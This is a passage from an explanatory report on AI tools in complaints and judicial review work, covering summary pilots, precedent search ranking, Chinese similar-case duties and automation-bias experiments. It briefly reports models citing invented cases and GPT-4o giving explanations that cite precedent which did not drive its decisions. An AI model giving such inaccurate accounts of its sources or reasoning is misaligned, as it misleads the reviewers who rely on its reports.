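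| Would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

Each pilot took place in two decision-making units, which the department chose because they were available. The 23-minute saving came from reviewing the transcript, which must have taken about 72 minutes without the tool. Of the 37 minutes saved by policy search, about 12 came before the interview and 25 while staff were writing the decision. Staff logged their own times, so the figures depend on how accurately and honestly they did so.

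Technical specialists checked every interview summary before a decision-maker could use it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and staff handled those cases in the usual way. Sargeant points out that the evaluation does not explain where these errors came from or how serious they were. The evaluation also gives no figure for the specialists' time, which a department would have to subtract from the saving. Without the checks, about one in eleven of the summaries given to decision-makers would be inaccurate or incomplete.

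The removal also kept the faulty summaries that the specialists had caught from reaching decision-makers, so the pilot could not test whether decision-makers would have noticed the faults themselves.

Users liked the summaries but had reservations. In the survey, which had 26 replies, 77% said the tool helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% said it gave the right amount of information, and 23% (about six people) were not fully confident in the information it provided. Some complained that the summary did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. The policy search provided references, and staff had to open the full policy note before relying on it. Users said the search gave enough information and references for 82% of queries, and 79% were confident that it represented the notes accurately.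 Even so, three-quarters thought further development could make it more useful.

Quality checkers reviewed a sample of decisions from each pilot and found similar results with and without the tools. The evaluation does not give the size of the samples. It found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality in the summary pilot, but the numbers were too small to test other groups properly.

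The Home Office looked for over-reliance by interviewing users, including 11 who had used the summary tool. None of the 11 thought that the summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people cannot report being misled by an omission they never noticed. The department also maintains that the tool replaces no part of the process. But if staff spent 23 fewer minutes on the transcript, they read less of it, read it faster or reread it less often. Less rereading would be fairly harmless, and several users described the summary as a refresher, but the pilot did not record how much of the transcript anyone read.

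In a written ministerial answer to Parliament on 24 March, *Asylum*, Norris (2026) stated that all asylum decision-makers could use the policy search, that the summary tool was awaiting roll-out and that the department was developing a letter-writing assistant. On 20 April, in another answer headed *Asylum*, Norris (2026) confirmed that the summary tool was still not in operational use.

Asylum caseworkers make first-instance administrative decisions rather than settle disputes between two parties. Some of the findings should still apply to complaints, since complaints staff also read long accounts by people with a great deal at stake, and a small detail can decide the case in both settings. The pilots cannot show whether a summary is fair to both sides of a dispute, because an interview transcript contains only one side's case. Summaries may also work less well for panels than they did in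 the pilots. A caseworker who already knows the claim has some chance of noticing that a summary has left something out, but a panel member who first learns of the complaint from the summary has almost no chance of doing so.

### Pointing into the file or replacing it

Highlighting also saves reading time, but keeps the original text in front of the reader. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) compared highlighting with summaries in an experiment with 206 students from nine American law schools. Each student read three legal complaints and answered detailed questions about them. The researchers randomly gave students a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, AI highlighting of its text, both or neither.

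Students with no help took just over 22 minutes on average. Those with only highlighting took under 16, about 30% less, and their answers were just as accurate. Highlighting did not change how students rated the strength of the cases or whether they scrolled to the end. The summaries had no effect on any measured outcome, and students with both summaries and highlighting appeared to be slower than those with only highlighting.

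The result does not prove that summaries are useless. A single sentence could hardly help with a question about a debt collector's address, and the model predates the 2022 experiment. Nielsen and colleagues also used only the 58 out of 100 complaints whose summaries two attorneys had judged good enough to publish. Their experiment therefore tested good summaries and, like the Home Office pilot, did not show what readers do with bad ones.

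Newer tools have improved the quality of legal work more than earlier ones. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave 137 law students six legal tasks, including analysing a complaint. Some students used Vincent AI, which searches legal sources before it answers, some used OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons in steps before it answers, and some had no AI. Both tools raised productivity by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks and improved quality in at least four, with weaker students gaining most.

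Sargeant notes that AI also led participants to oversimplify the legal question in some tasks, and that those using o1-preview sometimes cited invented cases. Oversimplifying is the more worrying error when a complaint contains two grievances, because an analysis written with AI can be clearer and better argued, and earn a higher mark, yet omit a question that somebody needed answered.

Some evidence suggests that starting with AI does not leave people with a poorer grasp of a case. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports on a later trial by Schwarcz and others with about 100 students. Using AI in the early stages did not reduce the students' later understanding of the legal principles. But this finding is about principles, and a complaint often depends on a fact on one page of the file.

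A tool can give a written answer and link it to the source. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe one they built for debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant had not responded. The files averaged about 55 pages. For each legal requirement, the software finds relevant passages and discards any quotation it cannot locate in the file. It then writes a recommendation, with a link from each quotation to its page.

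In a trial with 66 law students, those who had the tool were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. They saved the most time mainly on requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact. Students caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that they would probably have avoided on their own. Worledge and colleagues did not test the recommendations without the quotations, so the trial cannot show how much the links contributed. The tool also covered only seven fixed requirements and would not have checked for problems outside them.

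A link from a summary to its source lets a reader check what the summary contains, and may also lead to something it leaves out. In the bank complaint, an investigator who clicked on the customer's request for a refund would land near the end of her letter and might happen to notice the frozen account, perhaps one paragraph below. Marking the passages the summary doesn't use would be more reliable, because staff could read those first. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes a similar approach to witness testimony, aiming to show reviewers both omissions and unsupported claims.

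A cheaper safeguard, which needs no software, is for the body to send the complainant the list of issues before the investigation starts and ask what is missing. Some people won't reply, and others will add many points. But the bank customer knows that her account was frozen for nineteen days, and she would see at once that the list leaves this out.

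## Retrieving similar past decisions

Once the investigator in the bank complaint has a list of issues, they will want to know how the scheme has decided similar frauds. Precedent retrieval means searching past decisions for those most like the present case, and "precedent" here includes non-binding decisions. Software can search tens of thousands of decisions in seconds. Researchers have hardly studied how this affects complaints panels, so most of the evidence below comes from experiments with judges and from Chinese courts.

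### From an archive to a short list

The software splits each past decision into passages, often a few paragraphs long, because a whole decision covers too many subjects to match well. An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers train the model to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. For example, "He told me to move my savings" and "the customer transferred funds to a fraudster" can get similar lists even though they share almost no words.

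When the investigator enters the new complaint, the same model turns it into a list of numbers, and the software calculates how close that list is to each stored one. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Dividing by the lengths stops a passage from scoring well just because its numbers are large.

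An older version of the method counts words, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose the software counts only "warning", "payment" and "illness". These words appear 2, 2 and 1 times in the complaint, 4, 3 and 0 times in an earlier decision that rejected a complaint, and 1, 2 and 2 times in another that upheld one.

Rejected: (2×4 + 2×3 + 1×0) ÷ (3 × 5) = 14 ÷ 15 = 0.93

Upheld: (2×1 + 2×2 + 1×2) ÷ (3 × 3) = 8 ÷ 9 = 0.89

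The rejection ranks first, even though only the other decision deals with a customer's illness.

Finally, the software sorts the passages by score and shows the top few. Some tools also pass these to a language model, which summarises them or uses them to answer a question, much as the Home Office's policy search tool did with country notes. A panel could then read a summary of five passages without opening the decisions they came from.

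### Similar words, different law

An embedding model will often place "the bank knew that she was ill" close to "the bank did not know that she was ill" because the two are nearly identical as text, but the legal difference may determine whether she gets a refund. Conversely, a decision about a stolen chequebook might settle what a bank owes a customer it knows to be vulnerable, yet share few words with a complaint about online fraud.

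Cases are alike in law when they share the facts that the rule makes relevant, and people disagree about which facts those are. Xu (2025), who examined more than 10,000 Chinese judgments from 2019 to 2021, gives an example. In a model decision published by China's Supreme People's Court, a car hit an elderly pedestrian with brittle bones, and the court did not treat her condition as a reason to reduce her compensation. Later courts have treated brittle bones from ageing differently from heart disease, and one refused to apply the decision to an eye injury that a child had caused with a twig. A search by wording might well group many of these injury cases together, even though the courts had to decide whether they were alike in law.

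The results also depend on the search text. The AI summary of the bank complaint described the payment and the on-screen warning but left out the customer's illness and her frozen account. If the investigator pastes that summary into the search box, the software is unlikely to rank decisions about illness or frozen accounts highly, and the investigator may miss relevant precedents.

### Forty decisions, five on the screen

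Suppose the archive contains 40 decisions relevant to the bank complaint. Ombudsmen upheld the complaint in 25 and rejected it in 15. The tool shows five of the 40 decisions.

If the tool drew five at random, the chance that all five would be rejections is:

(15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) = 0.0046, or about once in 220 draws

Ranking past decisions by wording can systematically favour one outcome. Decisions that reject a complaint may discuss the warning at length, because the warning is the reason the customer lost. If the search text also dwells on the warning, the five closest decisions could all be rejections, and every investigator who enters the same text will get the same five. Checking them would reveal no fault, because all five are real, relevant and correctly described. The panel would still think the scheme usually rejects such complaints, when it upholds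 five in eight.

The five closest decisions are all rejections, so the panel can't tell from them whether the ranking reflects a legal difference or a habit of phrasing. They might be the best guides if the warning is what decides these cases, but to check that, the panel would need to read some decisions that accepted the complaint.

Five is also so few that even a random draw would contain more rejections than upheld complaints about 26% of the time. Showing ten would make this less likely but would not correct a ranking that favours one kind of wording. A better display would give the overall count, 25 upheld and 15 rejected, and the closest decisions on each side. Somebody would still have to choose the minimum score for a decision to count as relevant, and lowering it could change the split.

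Gaps in the archive can skew the results however the system ranks them. If the archive holds only final decisions, it leaves out complaints that the firm settled after the investigator's assessment, which may include many of the customers' strongest cases. Coverage can also change without users noticing. China's public database held perhaps 70% of judgments in some years and regions, but from about 2021 coverage fell below 10% in some fields of law.

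A decision that predates a change in the rules can score as highly as one from last month. Preferring recent decisions helps, but it also pushes down older ones that are still right. New decisions also join the archive. If panels follow the five rejections in the next ten complaints of this kind, the archive will be split 25 to 25, and the ten new rejections will probably repeat the wording that put the first five at the top.

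### Do the precedents change the outcome?

A panel might decide first and then look for past decisions to support its conclusion. In that case, a skewed search would distort the panel's reasons but not the result.

Making a decision easier to find changes what judges cite. For *Trial by Internet*, Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues had 154 Wikipedia articles written, mostly by law students, about Irish Supreme Court decisions, and published a random half of them. In their 2022 draft, publication raised a decision's citations by 39% of the average earlier rate. Nearly all the increase came from the High Court, which hears cases at first instance and has the heavier workload. The wording of judgments that cited the decisions also moved closer to that of the articles, even excluding direct quotations.

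The researchers found more citations that approved of a decision but no clear change in citations that rejected or distinguished one. They infer that judges or their clerks were using Wikipedia to confirm support for their reasoning. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited because only 2% of all citations were negative. The researchers did not measure who won the cases.

The best-known test of how precedent affects outcomes suggests that it matters less than lawyers think. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) gave 31 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case. The defendant was a commander who had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically at the crimes. Some judges received an earlier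 decision of the tribunal that favoured upholding the conviction, and others one that favoured reversing it. The experiment also varied whether the defendant was remorseful or defiant, which should have made no legal difference.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45%. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would have the stronger effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and did not mention the defendant's character.

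The sample of 31 judges was small, and the precedent was weak and they were free to reject it. But *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports a similar result from 299 judges in seven countries. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, at most not much larger than that of irrelevant details about the defendant or of a sentence figure the judges had seen. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) found at best weak evidence that the law influenced 61 federal judges in a car accident case, and no effect of sympathy.

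If complaints panels behave like these judges, the five rejections might have little effect on the outcome of the bank complaint and appear mainly in the written reasons. That would cause a different problem, because the customer would receive an explanation based on decisions that had not persuaded anyone. But precedents could influence a panel more than they influenced the judges. Each judge in the war crimes experiments received only one earlier decision, whereas five decisions that agree look like evidence of the scheme's normal practice.

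### Models follow precedent more closely

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated the war crimes experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, running each of the four versions of the case 25 times. It compared the results with those of the 31 judges and of 91 law students, whom Spamann and Klöhn (2024) had tested on the same materials in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* The approximate percentages in this table are calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

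| | Upheld the conviction when precedent favoured upholding | Upheld the conviction when precedent favoured reversing |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 65% | 86% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% |

The judges went against the precedent, probably by chance because the group was so small, while GPT-4o's and the students' decisions shifted towards it. GPT-4o still upheld most convictions when the precedent favoured reversal, so it was far from following precedent mechanically. The difference between its decisions and the judges' was statistically significant only where the precedent favoured upholding the conviction. GPT-4o worked from summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment because the full texts were too long for it.

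Newer models mostly behaved the same way. In 12 of 14 further runs, with various models and settings, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions were runs of GPT-4.1, which at one setting leaned against the precedent.

A second experiment produced a wider gap. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the car accident case, in which the law determined which state's rules applied. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while 52% of the judges did so. Posner and Saran caution that some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion, or may have reflected reluctance to cap a badly injured woman's damages. Whether a complaints body would want the model's strictness depends partly on its rules. A scheme that decides by what is fair and reasonable expects its ombudsmen to depart from earlier decisions when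 the facts call for it.

In both experiments the researchers supplied the legal sources. When software chooses the cases and a model recommends an outcome based on them, the search ranking has much more influence on the result. A model that follows precedent closely will probably recommend rejection if it receives the five rejections, and might have recommended a refund if it had received five of the other 25 decisions. The panel would then see a recommendation and five past decisions that all agree, but the recommendation is not independent support because the model based it on those decisions. Checking that the recommendation follows from them would not help, so the panel has to ask which decisions the search left out.

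A model's written explanation is a poor guide to what influenced its decision. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy for the defendant into account, precedent no longer affected its decisions, but it still mentioned precedent in 89% of its explanations. Citations in a draft decision therefore don't prove that the cited cases influenced the outcome, whether a model or a judge wrote the draft.

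### China's duty to search

Since 31 July 2020, Chinese judges have had to search for similar past cases in certain situations to make decisions more consistent, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2020). They must search when a case is going to a meeting of presiding judges or a judicial committee, when the rules are unclear or courts apply them differently, when court leaders are supervising the case, and whenever else a search seems necessary. Judges must comply with "guiding" cases and refer to other listed cases, according to China Daily's *SPC issues guidance on case retrieval for consistency in legal decisions* (2020).

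Chinese judges search for similar cases in order of court hierarchy. They start with the guiding cases, then check other Supreme People's Court decisions, those of their provincial high court, and those of the court above them and their own. They may stop at the first level with a match. Matches at the top level are rare, according to a first-hand account in Supreme People's Court Monitor's *How “Case Law” Works in the Chinese Courts* (2022), because there were only 173 guiding cases at the end of 2021. This order settles which decision has priority, but a judge who stops early may not learn how lower courts usually decide. According to China IP Law Update, judges must also search a database of selected cases that the Supreme People's Court added in 2024.

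*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes a court system called Same Type Case Reference, which finds comparable cases and also drafts judgments. Shanghai's "206" system for criminal cases recommends similar cases when a prosecutor enters the details of a case, according to *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (European Chinese Law Research Hub, 2026).

Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, draws on fieldwork and documents to describe platforms that warn judges when a draft departs from earlier rulings. Judges must then justify the departure to court leaders. Luo also reports that judges begin with a recommended outcome and then search for precedents to support it, but gives no figures for how common this is.

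The published judgments suggest a looser system. In about 85% of the disputes in which a similar-case search came up, the court appeared to ignore the parties' request for a search or the cases they submitted, and Xu found no appeal court that had expressly overturned a decision for failing to follow a guiding case. Both accounts could be right, because pressure from a deviation alert would not appear in the published text. Courts keep their search results in an internal part of the file that the parties and their lawyers can't see, and judgments almost never identify the similar cases.

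Little evidence shows how far the search duty has made decisions more consistent. *Does China Achieve the Goal of Treating Like Cases Alike?* (Chen, 2024) used cosine similarity and other measures on 523 judgments to examine how the similarity of cases relates to the similarity of their reasoning and verdicts. This kind of analysis can describe consistency, but showing that the search duty caused it would require comparing judgments from before and after July 2020, or from courts with and without the software. Similar wording is also an unreliable sign of equal treatment, because judges who copy phrases from the cases they retrieve will produce similar texts whatever they decide.

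Some Chinese judges have used these searches to establish facts. One looked up the usual daily compensation for a lorry that was off the road. Another court took details of a married couple's finances from two earlier cases about a different debt. A complaints body with a searchable archive could do the same and find, for example, that the bank customer had complained about two other banks. She might have a good explanation, but she could give it only if she knew about the search.

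### Errors, and what a search can find

A retrieval tool can miss a relevant decision or show an irrelevant one. If a language model writes the answer, it can also misstate a real decision or cite one that doesn't exist. Listing passages taken from the archive avoids invented citations, and readers can catch most misstatements by opening the decision itself.

Posner and Saran cite a 2024 finding by Dahl and colleagues that language models hallucinated between 58% and 88% of the time on legal queries and tasks. Those figures describe older models answering legal questions, so they are a poor guide to a current tool that searches an archive first. Posner and Saran's second paper cites a more encouraging finding by Mentzingen and colleagues (2025) that language models could identify relevant precedents in a database, and that performance stayed high when the case was shortened to its key details.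 That finding would apply to the bank complaint only if whoever shortened it had recognised the illness as a key detail.

A tool that rarely invents citations can still miss relevant decisions. In the example of the 40 decisions, the tool made no false statement and all five results were relevant, so its precision was 100%. However, its recall was 12.5% (5 out of 40), and it found none of the 25 decisions in the customer's favour. No list of five could have had a higher recall, so the split between outcomes needs checking too. A scheme could take 50 closed complaints, have staff search the archive thoroughly by hand for similar decisions, and compare the share of upheld complaints in their lists with the share in the tool's top results.

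Without search software, a panel also sees only a selection of past decisions, namely those its members remember and those the parties send in. A bank that answers hundreds of complaints can keep a file of the decisions that went its way, while the customer has probably never read a decision. Two customers who lost money to the same fraud may get different answers because different ombudsmen dealt with them. A search would show the second ombudsman what the first had decided, and the second could then follow it or explain why this case is different.

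Searching by meaning can also find decisions that nobody on the current staff remembers. For example, an ombudsman who has since retired might have decided nine years ago that a bank should have telephoned a customer it knew to be unwell before releasing a large payment. A keyword search for "fraud" would miss the case if the decision used only the word "deception". An embedding search could put it on the first page of results, as long as the investigator's search text mentioned the customer's illness.

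## How an AI suggestion changes a reviewer's judgement

By now, software may have given the investigator in the bank complaint a label, a summary, a list of issues and five past rejections. Suppose it also suggests rejecting the complaint, though the investigator is free to disagree. Researchers have studied this situation with students in simulated cockpits, paid volunteers judging invented crimes, and American judges setting bail. They have hardly studied complaints staff, so all the evidence below comes from other fields.

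### Why people accept a suggestion

The simplest reason a reviewer might accept an AI suggestion is that it saves effort. Checking the suggestion means reading sixty pages, while accepting it takes one click. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites earlier findings that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too much on automated advice. Complaints staff with a backlog face both. In a randomised experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a data-labelling task and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work.

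People in that experiment who already viewed AI favourably also let more errors through. If a tool has been right forty times in a row, a busy person has some reason to trust it and check its next suggestion less carefully, but is then less likely to notice when it gets one wrong.

AI tools often highlight the parts of a text or image that seem important, which can also draw attention away from the rest. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, warn that tired users may look only at the highlighted parts. Even an investigator who distrusts the tool might examine every highlighted passage closely and never read a letter it didn't highlight. This doesn't always happen, since the law students in the highlighting experiment scrolled to the end of the document as often with highlighting as without.

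A suggested figure can anchor even a reviewer who doesn't trust it. The ombudsman who thought the AI's £150 for distress was too low still awarded less than they would have without the suggestion.

Finally, reviewers may have to justify overriding a suggestion but not accepting it. In Catalonia, officials use a tool called RisCanvi to assess the risk that prison inmates will reoffend, and an official who changes its rating must have a second person validate the change. The Chinese judges in Luo's account must explain themselves to court leaders when they depart from earlier rulings. Under such rules, a reviewer who knows that a suggestion is wrong might still accept it to avoid the trouble.

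A scheme needs some idea of why staff accept a wrong suggestion before it chooses a remedy. More time per file would help staff who do so to save effort, but not an official who has spotted the error and dreads the paperwork of correcting it.

### Agreement, over-reliance and accuracy

Over-reliance means following the aid in cases where it is wrong. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting the aid's advice when it is right.

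Over-reliance = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

Under-reliance = right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions

Suppose software makes 100 suggestions to uphold or reject a complaint, and 80 are right. Two investigators each agree with 80 of the 100.

| | Investigator A | Investigator B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Right suggestions accepted (of 80) | 76 | 62 |
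| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 20) | 4 | 18 |
| Over-reliance | 20% | 90% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 22.5% |
| Correct decisions | 92 | 64 |

Using a tool that is 80% accurate, investigator A makes decisions that are 92% accurate, while investigator B makes more mistakes than the tool does. A manager who looked only at how often they agreed with the tool would think they were equally careful.

Even these measures leave out what each investigator would have decided without the tool. The tool is helping if B would have got only 55 complaints right alone, but doing harm if B would have got 75 right. Finding out which is true requires comparing decisions made with and without the tool, ideally on randomly allocated cases.

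Officials' agreement with a tool is hard to interpret. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagreed with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the inmates it classed as high risk went on to reoffend. The officials may have approved its ratings without scrutiny, but the 18% covers only the high-risk ratings. If most inmates get a low rating and most of them don't reoffend, officials working alone might have agreed with the great majority of ratings anyway.

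A parole experiment also treated agreement as a measure of automation bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or deny parole using short profiles based on real criminal records. A decision counted as correct if it denied parole to someone who had in fact reoffended or granted it to someone who had not. The simulated AI was right exactly half the time.

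Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases and made the correct decision in 59.4%. These two averages are enough to work out what the agreement rate conceals. If people followed right advice a% of the time and wrong advice b% of the time, then:

Agreement: (a + b) ÷ 2 = 58.9

Accuracy: (a + 100 − b) ÷ 2 = 59.4

The calculation gives participants an accuracy of about 68% when the AI's advice was right and 50% when it was wrong, compared with about 60% without the AI. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy barely changed even though the advice had changed a good number of decisions.

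### When the aid is wrong

Much of the research goes back to the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier. In an experiment they published with Mark Burdick in 1999, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some also had a highly reliable but imperfect automated aid that alerted them to events requiring a response. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong alert, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments showed that it was wrong.

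The students without the aid had to watch the instruments themselves, much as an investigator without a summary has to find the important points in the bank file. An aid that usually flags the important points gives people less reason to look for others, which may be why omissions persist.

Agudo and colleagues cite a similar result from medicine. In an experiment by Lyell and others, prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when electronic prescribing software wrongly warned that a drug was unsuitable for the patient.

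In a recent experiment, wrong advice from a simulated AI led people to make errors in a task they can do almost perfectly without help. Participants in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* classified samples made up of dark and light cells. The AI always gave wrong advice on samples that were 60% dark and 40% light. People working without it misclassified 4% of these samples, while people who had its advice misclassified between 32% and 35%, even though they could see the samples and were free to ignore the AI.

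The right answer to a complaint is rarely as clear as which colour most of the cells are. Reviewers could therefore depend more on a suggestion, because they have less to check it against, or they could be more willing to question it. The experiments on simple tasks can't show which.

### Judging before or after seeing the suggestion

Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see an AI system's rating before or after making their own judgement. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged three defendants using witness statements. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the rating first and could confirm or change it before giving a separate judgement. The other group gave their own judgement before seeing the rating.

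In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the wrong rating reached the verdict that the statements supported, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. Those who judged first were then shown the rating too, and only 43% of them gave the right final answer, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34% at the same step. The number of correct answers among those who judged first fell from 49 to 32 out of 74, so at least 17 people gave up a correct judgement after seeing the wrong rating.

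Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong rating, and 58 gave the right answer. The other 67 chose "medium", the option between the AI's rating and the evidence. Their answers were also wrong, and the AI's rating had probably influenced many of them, although they would appear to have resisted the AI if we counted only agreement with it.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 in nine cases with clearer evidence. The AI was wrong in three of them. When the evidence pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating gave an average of 18, while those who had already seen the wrong rating gave 28. When the evidence pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The wrong rating therefore shifted judgements by about ten points, even in cases that people could easily have decided alone. Once both groups had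 seen the ratings, only about 30% of each gave the right answer in all three cases.

If a complaints panel used such a scale to set compensation, a shift of this size might be the difference between £150 and £250, and nobody would record the change as agreement with the software.

The first experiment also showed a benefit from seeing the AI's rating first. The AI was right in two cases, and 63% of people who had seen its rating judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not. In the second experiment, the same comparison showed no significant difference. Correct advice may therefore help less than wrong advice harms, but this was a simulation with volunteers who had no reason to care about the defendants.

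### Advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits what a person already believes about a group. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants estimated whether defendants would reoffend, and relied more on an algorithm's advice when it predicted a high risk for a black defendant or a low risk for a white one.

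In other experiments, members of the public in the Netherlands assessed teachers using a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence. The participants showed no general automation bias, but they followed the prediction more readily when it gave a low rating to a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A prediction from a human expert had much the same effect.

A third experiment of this kind, with Dutch civil servants, didn't find the selective pattern. It took place soon after a national scandal in which the tax authority used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. The scandal may have made the civil servants more careful, in which case the result might not hold elsewhere or last.

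Selective adherence is hard to detect because the average override rate can look acceptable. In the bank complaint, an investigator who assumes that elderly customers get confused about what they have approved might accept a suggestion to reject an 80-year-old's complaint but question the same suggestion for a 35-year-old's. A scheme could detect this only by comparing override rates across groups, which requires data on age, disability or ethnicity that it may not hold.

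### Experts doing their own work

Many laboratory studies use people recruited online, who earn more by finishing quickly and will never meet anyone the decision affects. Ziadeh and Knoche looked at whether this could explain why studies disagree. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. (Their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the numbers are approximate.)

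Five of the studies that found automation bias used online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of the subject. Two others used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their real work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. The remaining three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on the kind of work they normally do.

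This is a good reason not to apply the figures from the cell-sorting task directly to ombudsmen. But the survey covers few studies, and expertise, motivation and realism tend to occur together in them, so it is hard to tell which one protects people from automation bias. Agudo and colleagues used ordinary volunteers partly because Green and Chen had reported that laypeople and professionals behave alike. If motivation is what matters, an experienced investigator under time pressure could behave more like an online worker than the survey suggests.

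There is also field evidence that staff can spot bad advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied an American hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where software gave call screeners a risk score for each report. Because of a fault, the software sometimes displayed the wrong score. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This setting is closer to complaints triage than most of the experiments are. But the screeners also had their own information, including the caller's account. A complaints handler who sees only a label and a summary would have less to check the suggestion against.

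People often ignore good advice as well. This tendency, called algorithm aversion, can persist even when users have clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate than they are. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal courts. In one of the experiments it describes, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, then showed them a computer program's prediction and let them revise their own. Participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases. Knowing that the program was right 68% of the time may have made them cautious. In another experiment, by Green and Chen, algorithmic advice made participants more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm, so they must have rejected a good deal of useful advice.

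Under-reliance on the software could harm the bank customer just as much. If the software correctly flagged that the bank knew about her illness and a sceptical ombudsman ignored the flag, she would lose her refund through human error.

### Randomised trials with judges

The best field evidence comes from bail decisions. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a score that predicts whether an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. It uses the person's age and eight facts from their criminal record, and a local formula turns the result into a recommendation, which the judge may accept, modify or ignore.

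In Dane County, Wisconsin, staff gave the judge the score only when the case number was even, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Imai, Shin and colleagues report a second trial, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, in *Triage Score* (2026). The percentages below come from the counts and shares in the two papers.

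| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Dane County** | | |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Release recommended: judge released without cash bail | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail recommended: judge imposed it | 43% | 52% |
| **Utah** | | |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 42% | 48% |
| Release recommended: judge released without cash bail | 20% | 28% |
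| Release not recommended: judge did not release | 85% | 84% |

In Dane County, the judge's decision matched the algorithm's recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not been shown it and in 76% when the judge had. Showing the recommendation increased agreement by less than six percentage points, so someone who saw only the 76% might have greatly overestimated the algorithm's influence. The increase in Utah was about the same.

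The recommendation seems to have had the most effect where it differed from what the judges usually did. In Dane County the algorithm was harsher than the judge, and the judge's decisions changed most when it recommended cash bail. In Utah the judges were harsher than the algorithm, and their decisions changed most when it recommended release. The papers do not test this pattern, and part of it may arise because judges who already agree with the recommendation in 85% of cases have little room to agree more.

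It is harder to find out whether the decisions got better, because when a judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released without it. Since defendants were allocated to the two groups at random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge released fewer of these people in one group, the judge must have imposed unnecessary bail on more of them. The researchers can therefore compare mistakes in the two groups using only the defendants whom the judge released.

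Seeing the recommendation moved the judge's decisions slightly towards it, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it didn't significantly change how often the judge was wrong on this measure. The recommendation alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it called for cash bail for people who would not have offended.

The Utah trial resembles complaints work more closely because the judges decided on the papers, without a hearing or arguments from either side. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and any criminal records they chose to look up. Judges who saw the score still refused release in most of the cases where it recommended release, although having so little information might have led them to depend heavily on it.

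### Who overrides, and why

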